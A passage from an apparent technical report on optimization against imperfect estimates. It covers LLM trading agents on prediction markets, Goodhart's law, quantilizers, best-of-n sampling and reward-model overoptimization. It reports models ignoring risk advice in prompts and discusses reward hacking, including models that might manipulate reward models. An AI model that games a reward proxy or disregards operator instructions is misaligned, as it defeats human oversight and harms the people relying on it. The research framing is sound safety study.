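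The table repeats the calculation for other true chances, with the price and the forecast unchanged.

| True chance | Growth per bet, full Kelly (40%) | Growth per bet, quarter Kelly (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +8.6% | +3.6% |
| 0.60 | −0.2% | +1.5% |
| 0.55 | −4.4% | +0.5% |
| 0.50 | −8.3% | −0.5% |

Full Kelly betting stops growing wealth once the stated edge is about twice the real one. Quarter Kelly reaches that point when the stated edge is about eight times the real one. Neither grows wealth if the real edge is zero or negative.

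When an agent bets the full Kelly stake, with p as its probability and q as the market price, a win multiplies its wealth by p/q and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Its growth rate is therefore its average log score minus the market's, where the log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The agent gets richer in the long run only if its forecasts have a higher average log score than the market's prices.

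Wang and colleagues use quarter Kelly because their probabilities are estimates, and they describe scaling down as standard practice. An operator can also estimate the fraction from the agent's log by regressing the result minus the price on the edge, using every contract the agent forecast, including those it didn't buy. The slope, k, is the share of each edge that is real on average. If the agent's forecast is p and the price is q, the corrected forecast is q + k(p − q), and its Kelly stake is k times the original, so quarter Kelly is right when a quarter of the stated edge is real. An operator who knows k can also drop the bets whose corrected edge doesn't cover the trading costs, whereas quarter Kelly only makes those bets smaller.

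### Five policies for the same forecasts

Wang and colleagues tested Raven-Agent's trading rules by replaying its earlier Polymarket forecasts. All five policies used the same probabilities and prices, so they differed only in which contracts they bought and how much they staked.

| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
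| Same trades, stakes proportional to edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on every edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter Kelly and hard limits | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

The second row is the best evidence in this literature that large edges can be mistakes. The return fell from −10.7% to −55.5% when money was moved towards larger edges. It would have stayed near −10.7% on average if returns were unrelated to the size of the edge, so the contracts with the largest edges did far worse than the others. Requiring an edge of at least 5 points barely helped, which makes sense if the worst forecasts had the largest edges.

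Raven-Agent's filters reject a forecast when the market data are old, the forecasting module reports low confidence, few contracts are for sale, or the agent already has too much money on the same event. With $10 staked on each trade, the 16 trades they removed lost about $42 of the $160 staked. The remaining 42 trades also lost money at that flat stake, so the profit in the last row came from the sizes of the bets.

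That is puzzling, because Kelly stakes also rise with the edge. One difference is that Kelly puts more money on expensive contracts, whose market prices also imply that they are likely to pay out. Available liquidity and a cap on each round's bets also limited the stakes. The replay didn't include a quarter-Kelly policy without the filters or an edge-proportional policy with them, so it can't show which part made the difference.

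In the full system, ordinary program code checks each order against five hard limits, which the language model can't override:

1. A cap on the size of a single trade.
2. A cap on the total amount in open positions.
3. A cap on the total amount riding on one event, since contracts such as oil at $100 and oil at $105 tend to win or lose together.
4. A stop-loss, which closes a position once its loss exceeds a fixed share of its cost.
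5. A drawdown halt, which blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak.

The replay held every position until the contract settled, or until a fixed end date, so it says nothing about the stop-loss.

The positive result is weak evidence that the system makes money. Wang and colleagues tested their own agent on at most 58 trades, and used market prices to value contracts that hadn't settled. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from resampling the trades as if they were independent, and several concerned related events. The forecasts were also poor. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.329 on the settled contracts, where lower is better. The forecasts that survived the filters scored 0.258, still slightly worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have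 scored.

Dropping any single trade left the return between 12.7% and 19.0%, so the result didn't depend on one lucky bet. A larger replay added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent and returned 5.9% at flat stakes, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. This replay contains no rejected trades, so it can't test the filters. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 from 20 predictions.

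### Good forecasts that lose money

Yang and colleagues collected forecasts from 23 language models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, another prediction market, all settled before October 11, 2025. Every model received the same news and prices. For each contract, a simple rule then put one dollar on whichever side had the higher ratio of forecast to price.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Money back per dollar |
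|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5 forecast about as well as the market and was better calibrated, yet it lost almost six cents per dollar. Selection can't explain all of that loss, since a forecaster that repeated the market price lost ten cents. Trading costs are part of the reason, because the prices of the two sides usually add up to slightly more than a dollar. GPT-5's disagreements with the market may therefore have contained some information, but too little to cover the costs. Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout lost more than the market forecaster, which suggests that their disagreements with the market made their bets worse. But the margins of error are 4 to 10 cents,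 so only Llama 4 Scout did clearly worse than the market forecaster.

The market forecaster is also an imperfect measure of costs. Its forecast is the price itself, rescaled so that the two sides add up to one. This makes the two ratios equal, so the rule as written buys the "yes" side every time. The average event had more than 50 contracts, most of them on unlikely outcomes. Bettors tend to overpay for long shots, so some of the ten cents may come from buying "yes" on overpriced contracts.

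A forecaster can be closer to the truth than another and still make less money. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60. Forecaster A says 0.45 and B says 0.90. A has the better Brier score (0.26 against 0.33) but buys the wrong side. If both buy a fixed number of contracts, A loses 10 cents per contract on average and B gains 10 cents. With full Kelly stakes, B would bet 80% of its wealth each time, and its wealth would shrink by about 25% per bet, compared with 2.5% for A. Being on the right side of the price is enough to profit on average from small, fixed bets, but larger bets also require an accurate probability.

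Training a model to be right more often can reduce its profits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which the most accurate agent returned −14.8%. An agent can raise its accuracy by backing favorites, but its profits depend on whether those favorites are worth their price.

Yang and colleagues found that several models forecast better than the market long before an event was settled, but the market overtook them as the date approached because prices reflected the latest news sooner. A model that disagrees with the market late is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that disagrees early. Raven-Agent's time-adjusted score favors contracts that settle soon, so it may lead the agent to bet against the prices that are hardest to beat.

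Models also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market. This can create false edges on long shots. If the market gives an outcome 95% and a model gives it 90%, a contract against it costs 5 cents but appears to be worth 10. A program that ranks bets by value per dollar would calculate an expected return of twice its stake.

### Simulated trades against real order books

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded Polymarket prices, news and orders between February 6 and 12, 2026, and let seven language models choose trades. The simulation bought contracts from the sellers listed at that moment, spending up to $10 per trade, scaled by the model's stated confidence. It discarded trades with confidence below 0.6.

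Models labeled each trade with one or more strategies. A "value bet" is a bet on a large edge, where the model's forecast implies that the market's odds are clearly wrong. A "news catalyst" trade relies on a specific news item.

| Model | Average confidence | Share correct | Return, all trades | Return, value bets | Return, news trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.86 | 62% | +17.6% | +19.2% | +50.0% |
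| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 75% | +6.2% | +7.2% | +20.7% |
| Trinity Large | 0.87 | 43% | −9.2% | −9.7% | +16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.84 | 54% | −11.4% | −10.9% | +19.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 59% | −12.1% | −11.7% | +6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.84 | 58% | −17.8% | −17.8% | −19.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.81 | 43% | −25.2% | −25.0% | −19.8% |

Every model was overconfident about the trades it chose, by 11 to 44 points if confidence is read as a probability. Poor forecasting and selection both contribute to that gap, but we can't separate their effects because the figures exclude the contracts that the models skipped. The models labeled at least 80% of their trades as value bets, which leaves few other trades for comparison. Six of the seven models did better on news trades, and five of those six made a profit on them. An edge may be more trustworthy when the model can cite information that the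 price doesn't yet reflect.

The two profitable models may have been lucky. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return per trade divided by its standard deviation, was 0.02 for MiMo-V2-Flash and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model made about 5,100 predictions. Even if all of them led to independent trades, a ratio of 0.02 would put the average return only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. A few long shots that paid more than ten times the stake produced much of the gain. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 had ratios between −0.17 and −0.22, so their losses are much harder to attribute to luck.

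The two profitable models kept most of their returns with stakes of up to $100. As stakes approached $1,000, the profits largely disappeared because the models used up the cheapest offers and had to buy at worse prices. The forecasts were the same, so this loss came purely from execution.

### Live trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell.

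| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades | Settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues think some models did better than others mainly because their first predictions were accurate. The evidence for this is limited. GLM-4.7 lost the least, although fewer than a third of its settled positions made money. The share of winning bets is also hard to interpret without the prices, because someone who buys contracts at 10 cents can profit by winning 15% of the time.

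Weather contracts, mostly on daily temperatures, made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Other traders in those markets probably follow specialized forecasts, so a general-purpose model that disagrees with the price is likely to be wrong. That fits the selection account, but the study didn't compare the models' probabilities with the prices, so nobody can calculate how large the models' stated edges were or how much of each edge was real.

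Trading costs and poor timing clearly played a part. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents when it can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake. The models closed 51% to 83% of their positions before settlement, and most models lost money on average on these early sales. Some sold winning positions too soon and held losing ones until settlement. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) likewise reports that frequent trading can do badly because of fees and settlement losses, while simple strategies that allow for fees can stay competitive. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) objects to using profit to measure forecasting at all, since profit also reflects timing, bet sizes and appetite for risk.

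Related positions could also lose money at the same time. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct forecasts. Five days later, several such positions settled against it, and its account fell 9% in under six hours.

Throughout, hard-coded rules stopped every model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market or spending money it didn't have. The prompt also contained advice on bet sizes and risk. Wang and colleagues write that only the hard-coded rules worked, and that the models frequently ignored the advice in the prompt. The *Prediction Arena* paper describes behavior consistent with this, such as large bets in unfamiliar categories, but gives no count of ignored instructions. The largest single loss on a settled position was $928, which is within the 15% cap for a $10,000 account. The cap kept any one bet from ruining an account, but it didn't prevent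 a long series of smaller losses.

The same six models lost much less on Polymarket, where they could search for any market. They lost an average of 1.1% there from February 9 to March 9. Zhang and colleagues give −22.6% as the Kalshi average for the same four weeks, but this looks too large because, according to their own results, the average Kalshi account lost only about 10% of its starting value between February 14 and March 9. The Polymarket average includes one model that made no trades and another that made only 18, so part of the difference may be that less money was at risk.

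A few runs made money. Before the main test, Grok 4.20 earned 10.9% on Kalshi in 23 days with real money. Anyone who had chosen it for that record would have lost 20.0% over the following 57 days. Four newer models also traded with simulated money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi with five trades, GLM-5 gained 0.3% on Polymarket with four, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% on Polymarket. Three days are too few to tell skill from luck, and simulated orders always went through, whereas real ones often failed because nobody was selling at the price shown.

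### Betting against the favorites at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four chatbots forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. The chatbots could search the web, and most of them cited the betting odds in their reasoning. Three of the four made a profit.

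| Agent | Bets | Total staked | Return | Share of bets against the favorite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |

The forecasts hardly differed. All four agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the odds. On the log score, which determines whether full Kelly betting grows wealth, Grok and Claude beat the odds by 0.004 and 0.001 per match. Those leads are tiny compared with the bookmaker's margin of about 5%, and Claude still lost money because of which outcomes it backed.

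Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favorite more than half the time. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four agents, but their own figures show that Grok gained 33% on such bets. Grok made only five of them, so its gain is weak evidence against their conclusion.

Favorites did unusually well in this tournament, so not all the losses on bets against them came from mistaken edges. Favorites whose odds implied a chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Anyone who bet against them would probably have lost money, however well they chose. The three profits aren't evidence of skill either, because staking $100 on the favorite in every match would have earned $1,041, or 10.0%, without any forecasting. The samples are also so small that, if all stakes had been equal, luck alone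 would typically have moved Claude's return by about 14 percentage points and Grok's by about 8.

The agents also sized their bets differently. Grok staked more when it was more confident, with a correlation of 0.85 between stake and confidence. Claude's correlation was −0.20, because it tended to stake more on unlikely results that it considered underpriced. In PolyBench, scaling stakes by confidence gave every model a better return than equal stakes did, whereas scaling them by edge did very badly in the Raven-Agent replay. A likely reason is that an agent is usually most confident when the market agrees with it, and sees its largest edge when the market disagrees.

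## Limits on how hard a system optimizes

In the Raven-Agent replay, putting more money on the largest edges made the losses worse. The optimizer's curse alone can't explain this, because with the normal noise of the running example, the top-ranked option is still the best one to take, and a longer list still raises what the loop delivers. In other cases, searching harder lowers the true value of the chosen option. Lowering the forecast in the budget then still leaves the operator with a bad option, and it may be better to limit how hard the system searches.

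### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Two of them, the regressional and extremal forms, require only selection, so they can affect any system that ranks options by an estimate. The other two involve interference. In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching more. In the adversarial form, people with other goals exploit the measure.

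The regressional form is another name for the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable whenever the measure is imperfect. In the extremal form, selection leads the system to options for which the usual relationship between estimate and true value no longer holds. The forecasting model may be too simple, like the straight line that recommended a worthless treatment. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was built for.

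*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian correction handles it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because a system's behavior can change sharply as it searches harder.

To see the difference, suppose that one in a thousand options in the running example is faulty. The system always estimates its value at 10, but it is really worth −5. The other options are unchanged.

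| Options per cycle | True value of the choice, no faulty options | True value of the choice, with faulty options | Winning estimate, with faulty options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.32 | 8.01 |

A faulty option's estimate of 10 is higher than any ordinary option's, so the system picks a faulty option whenever the list contains one. That happens in 1% of cycles with ten options and in 63% with a thousand. The best list length is about 45. In longer lists, the added risk of picking a faulty option outweighs the improvement in the best ordinary option. This decline can't be detected from the estimates, because the winning estimate keeps rising as the list gets longer.

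### Heavy-tailed errors

Random errors can have the same effect if very large ones are common enough. The next table uses the true values from the running example and compares two kinds of noise, both with a standard deviation of 1. One kind is heavy-tailed. It follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which most errors are small but a few are very large.

| Estimate | Average true value, normal noise | Average true value, heavy-tailed noise |
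|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

Under heavy-tailed noise, estimates of 1 and 2 are more reliable than under normal noise, but an option with an estimate of 10 is worth less on average than one with an estimate of 1. True values of 5 or more almost never occur here, but errors that large sometimes do, so an extreme estimate is nearly always due to an extreme error.

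*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose a system accepts only options that score above a threshold, and the error in the scores is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the operator keeps raising the threshold, the average true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error has a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. The effect is weak with normal errors, but with power-law errors whose tail is thicker than that of the goal, higher scores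 go with lower true value among the top scores.

Independent errors of this kind can remove the gain from searching, but only errors that favor harmful options, as in the faulty-options example, can make the choice worse than a random one.

An operator who knew the distribution of the errors could avoid the problem by ranking options by posterior mean, however hard they searched. In the table, this ranking puts an estimate of 3 above an estimate of 10. Limits on optimization are for operators who don't know what the largest errors look like. Operators usually don't, because a log contains few of these errors.

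### Settling for good enough

A satisficer takes the first option whose estimate exceeds a bar. When some options are faulty and the bar is 2, it examines about 13 options on average, and 1.3% of the options it accepts are faulty. Making more options available does not change that share, which is the main attraction of the design.

The accepted options are still overestimated, for the reason given earlier about thresholds. Their average estimate is 2.73, but their average true value is 1.24. The bar also doesn't protect the system if the operator sets it too high. With a bar of 4, 30% of the accepted options are faulty and the average true value falls to 0.05. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold result could describe a satisficer, so when errors are heavy-tailed, using a very high bar is no better than picking at random.

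*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how to choose a reward threshold for an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. The agent visits every state, then stays in one picked at random from those with an observed reward above 1 − √c, where c is the share of corrupt states. If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of all states truly exceed that threshold, so at most a tenth of those that appear to exceed it can be corrupt. The rest have a true reward of at least 0.9, so the agent earns at least 0.81 on average. An agent that maximized observed reward could earn nothing, because it would go to a corrupt state whenever one showed the highest reward.

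A satisficer may also meet its bar in a way its designers didn't want. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to exceed a bar.

### Quantilizers

The announcement summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, for an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer requires a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, a program could draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, rank them, and pick one of the top ten at random.

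Taylor showed that the expected cost of a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The proof is short. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside share a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to scale them up by 1/q to make them add up to one. (An action on the boundary is scaled up by less.) For every action, therefore,

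P(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the cost c(a), which must not be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

The proof makes no assumption about the estimates, so the bound holds even if they are badly wrong. It also covers harms that the operator has never thought of.

No other rule with this guarantee can achieve a higher average estimate than a quantilizer. The guarantee limits each action to 1/q times its trusted probability, since the bound would fail if a rule exceeded that limit for some action and only that action caused harm. A quantilizer maximizes the average estimate by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

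In the faulty-options example, let the trusted distribution be the one that produces the options, so that faulty ones have a probability of 0.1%.

| Fraction q | Share of picks that are faulty | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 5% | 2% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.31 |

Faulty options rank at the very top, so the share of faulty picks equals the maximum the bound allows. Even so, a quantilizer with q = 1% does far better than a system that takes the best of 1,000 options and averages −2.32.

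This protection reduces performance when it isn't needed. Without faulty options, a quantilizer with q = 1% would deliver 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The loss can be much greater if excellent actions are very rare in the trusted distribution, because the ceiling applies to good actions as well as harmful ones.

### Choosing the trusted distribution

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution, and it is hard to show that a distribution is safe enough. Suppose an operator uses a log of 10,000 human decisions, none of which caused a disaster. The true disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With q = 1%, the bound then allows disasters in up to 3% of cycles.

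According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose a trading desk's winning trades bring in $100 and its losing trades lose $95, both averaged over all the trades it makes. The desk is profitable, but a quantilizer with q = 10% could raise the average losses as much as tenfold, to $950 per trade, with no guarantee of a similar rise in winnings. Good estimates would steer it towards the winning trades, but an operator who trusted the estimates that much would have little need for a quantilizer.

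Delegating to another system is a more favorable case for a quantilizer. It could avoid the objection that it might build a maximizer if people in the trusted distribution hardly ever build one.

### Using a quantilizer repeatedly

The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a harmful action has a one-in-a-million probability under the trusted distribution. With q = 1%, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most one in ten thousand per cycle. Over 10,000 cycles, these limits add up to 1, so the summed bound no longer limits the risk. If the quantilizer reached the limit in every cycle and the cycles were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 63%. Someone who followed the trusted distribution for 10,000 cycles would run a risk of about 1%.

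To keep the summed bound below 5% over 10,000 cycles, the operator must set q to at least 20%. In the original running example, a random pick from the top 20% is worth 0.99 on average, about half the 1.88 from the top 1%. An operator who runs the loop for longer must therefore accept a worse result per cycle or more total risk.

Adding up the per-cycle bounds limits total harm only when the harm from each action doesn't depend on the other actions. Suppose a trading program ruins its owner only if it makes the same risky bet six times in a row, and the trusted distribution gives that bet a probability of 10% each time. Six in a row then has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 10% can make the bet every time, which makes ruin certain without breaking the bound in any cycle.

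Applying the quantilizer to whole plans avoids this. If it samples plans of six decisions and picks from the top 10%, the probability of the ruinous plan is at most one in 100,000. But this also limits the probability of good plans. If each decision is like a cycle of the running example, a random plan from the top 10% is worth about 3.0 in total, compared with about 7.4 when each decision is chosen from its own top 10%. An operator would need a good reason to believe that harms don't build up across cycles before preferring to quantilize each decision separately.

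### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a simpler rule with a similar guarantee, called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually another language model, trained on people's judgments of which of two responses is better.

Best-of-n can raise the probability of any particular response by a factor of at most n. The system can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. If its probability in each draw is p, the chance of that is at most the sum over the draws, n × p. Best-of-n therefore has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but achieves less within it. In the running example, best-of-10 delivers 1.09, while a quantilizer with q = 10% delivers 1.24 because it ranks many more than ten options before picking at random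 from the top tenth.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses with high reward scores, usually comes with a different limit. Developers penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which the probability of each response has changed, taken over the new model's responses. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

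K = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while a few responses become vastly more likely. Suppose that one response in a million gets a reward of 1,000 or more, always by mistake. If training raises the share of these responses to 1%, they add at least 10 to the average reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. That is less than the divergence of best-of-2, even though these responses have become 10,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can always achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the original model.

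They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. In two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13, which is about the same divergence as taking the best of more than a million responses.

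That is reassuring about this one failure, at least for these two models. The result that light-tailed errors are harmless also depends on the error being independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a system optimizes a reward model harder. Because collecting human judgments at every step would have been expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then used the gold model to score the responses produced by optimizing a proxy. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell, a decline researchers call overoptimization.

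Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula from that earlier work as

R = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √K

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β. The gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, whatever the constants are.

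Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses. Correcting for response length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. People often suspect length in such declines because, if informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then favors long answers that are no better.

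The specific numbers in these curves are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small. Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating from the curves because more capable models might learn to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their experiments could not capture.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the original model can be at most

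σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the system moves from the original model. For best-of-10 it gives 1.67σ, slightly above the 1.54σ that a perfect reward model would achieve. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the system can't do better than pick the best relevant one among them.

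Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of training comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried values of n up to 8,192 for each proxy, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. The first two results are so close that the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but in both cases the peak score rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

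In the theory, the gain levels off but never falls, because the proxy is a posterior mean. The declines in experiments must therefore come from reward models that differ from the posterior mean, typically by scoring unusual responses too high.

### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, weighting each by e^(β × score). When β is zero, every response is equally likely, and when β is very large, the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. With β = 1, three responses that score 3, 2 and 0 have chances of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

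This kind of softening gives little protection against extreme scores. Suppose a list of 1,000 options from the running example includes a faulty one with an estimate of 10. With β = 1, the faulty option has a weight of about 22,000 and all the others together have about 2,700, so the system picks it about 89% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top ten would choose it 10% of the time, because it uses only the order of the estimates. When Aouad and colleagues replaced ordinary best-of-n with this kind of weighting, the peak gain depended on the amount of data in nearly the same way as before.

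Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network tends to predict poorly on unfamiliar responses. To penalize these responses, they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. The result resembles a lower confidence bound, except that the penalty depends on unfamiliarity rather than noise.

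A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three sets: grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard). Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n and at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone (best n → 512) | Penalty alone (best n → 512) | Both (best n → 512) |
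|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, generating more responses eventually lowered accuracy on all three sets, and on BIG-Bench Hard nearly every answer was wrong at n = 512. The penalty greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The penalty also needed a large weight to help much. In a separate test on GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at n = 512 by about one point, and a weight of 0.8 by almost ten.

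The middle column shows that picking the most typical response, without using the reward score, beat the combined rule on two of the three sets and came close on the third. This suggests that most of the improvement came from avoiding strange responses, and that this reward model added little outside grade-school math. A better reward model might add more.

Yu and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original distribution. The earlier method has strong theoretical guarantees, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, including good ones.

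The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. On GSM8K, stopping at the best n would have kept the reward model's accuracy at 79.3%, most of what the penalty achieved. But finding that n requires knowing which answers are correct, since the scores keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall. The operator of a loop can look for the best n by trying lists of different lengths and comparing the results. In the faulty-options example, even if each result revealed the true value exactly, showing that 30 options are better than 100 by twice the standard error of the difference would take about 1,600 cycles at each length. Showing that 30 are better than 1,000 would take only about five. Most of the trials with 1,000 options would end in a faulty choice, so it is safer to start with short lists and lengthen them gradually.

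## Thresholds for acting, caps and stopping rules

A system that always takes its top option will act even when that option isn't worth taking. An operator can let it take no action, cap its losses, or stop it when its results turn bad.

### When an action is worth taking

Suppose a successful action gains G, a failed one loses L, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the true chance of success is p, acting is worth

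p × G − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

If a correct forecast gains 1 and a wrong one loses 3, the system should act only when its confidence is above 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 per action. If those forecasts are right only 70% of the time, the average result is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The threshold doesn't prevent this loss, because 80% is above it.

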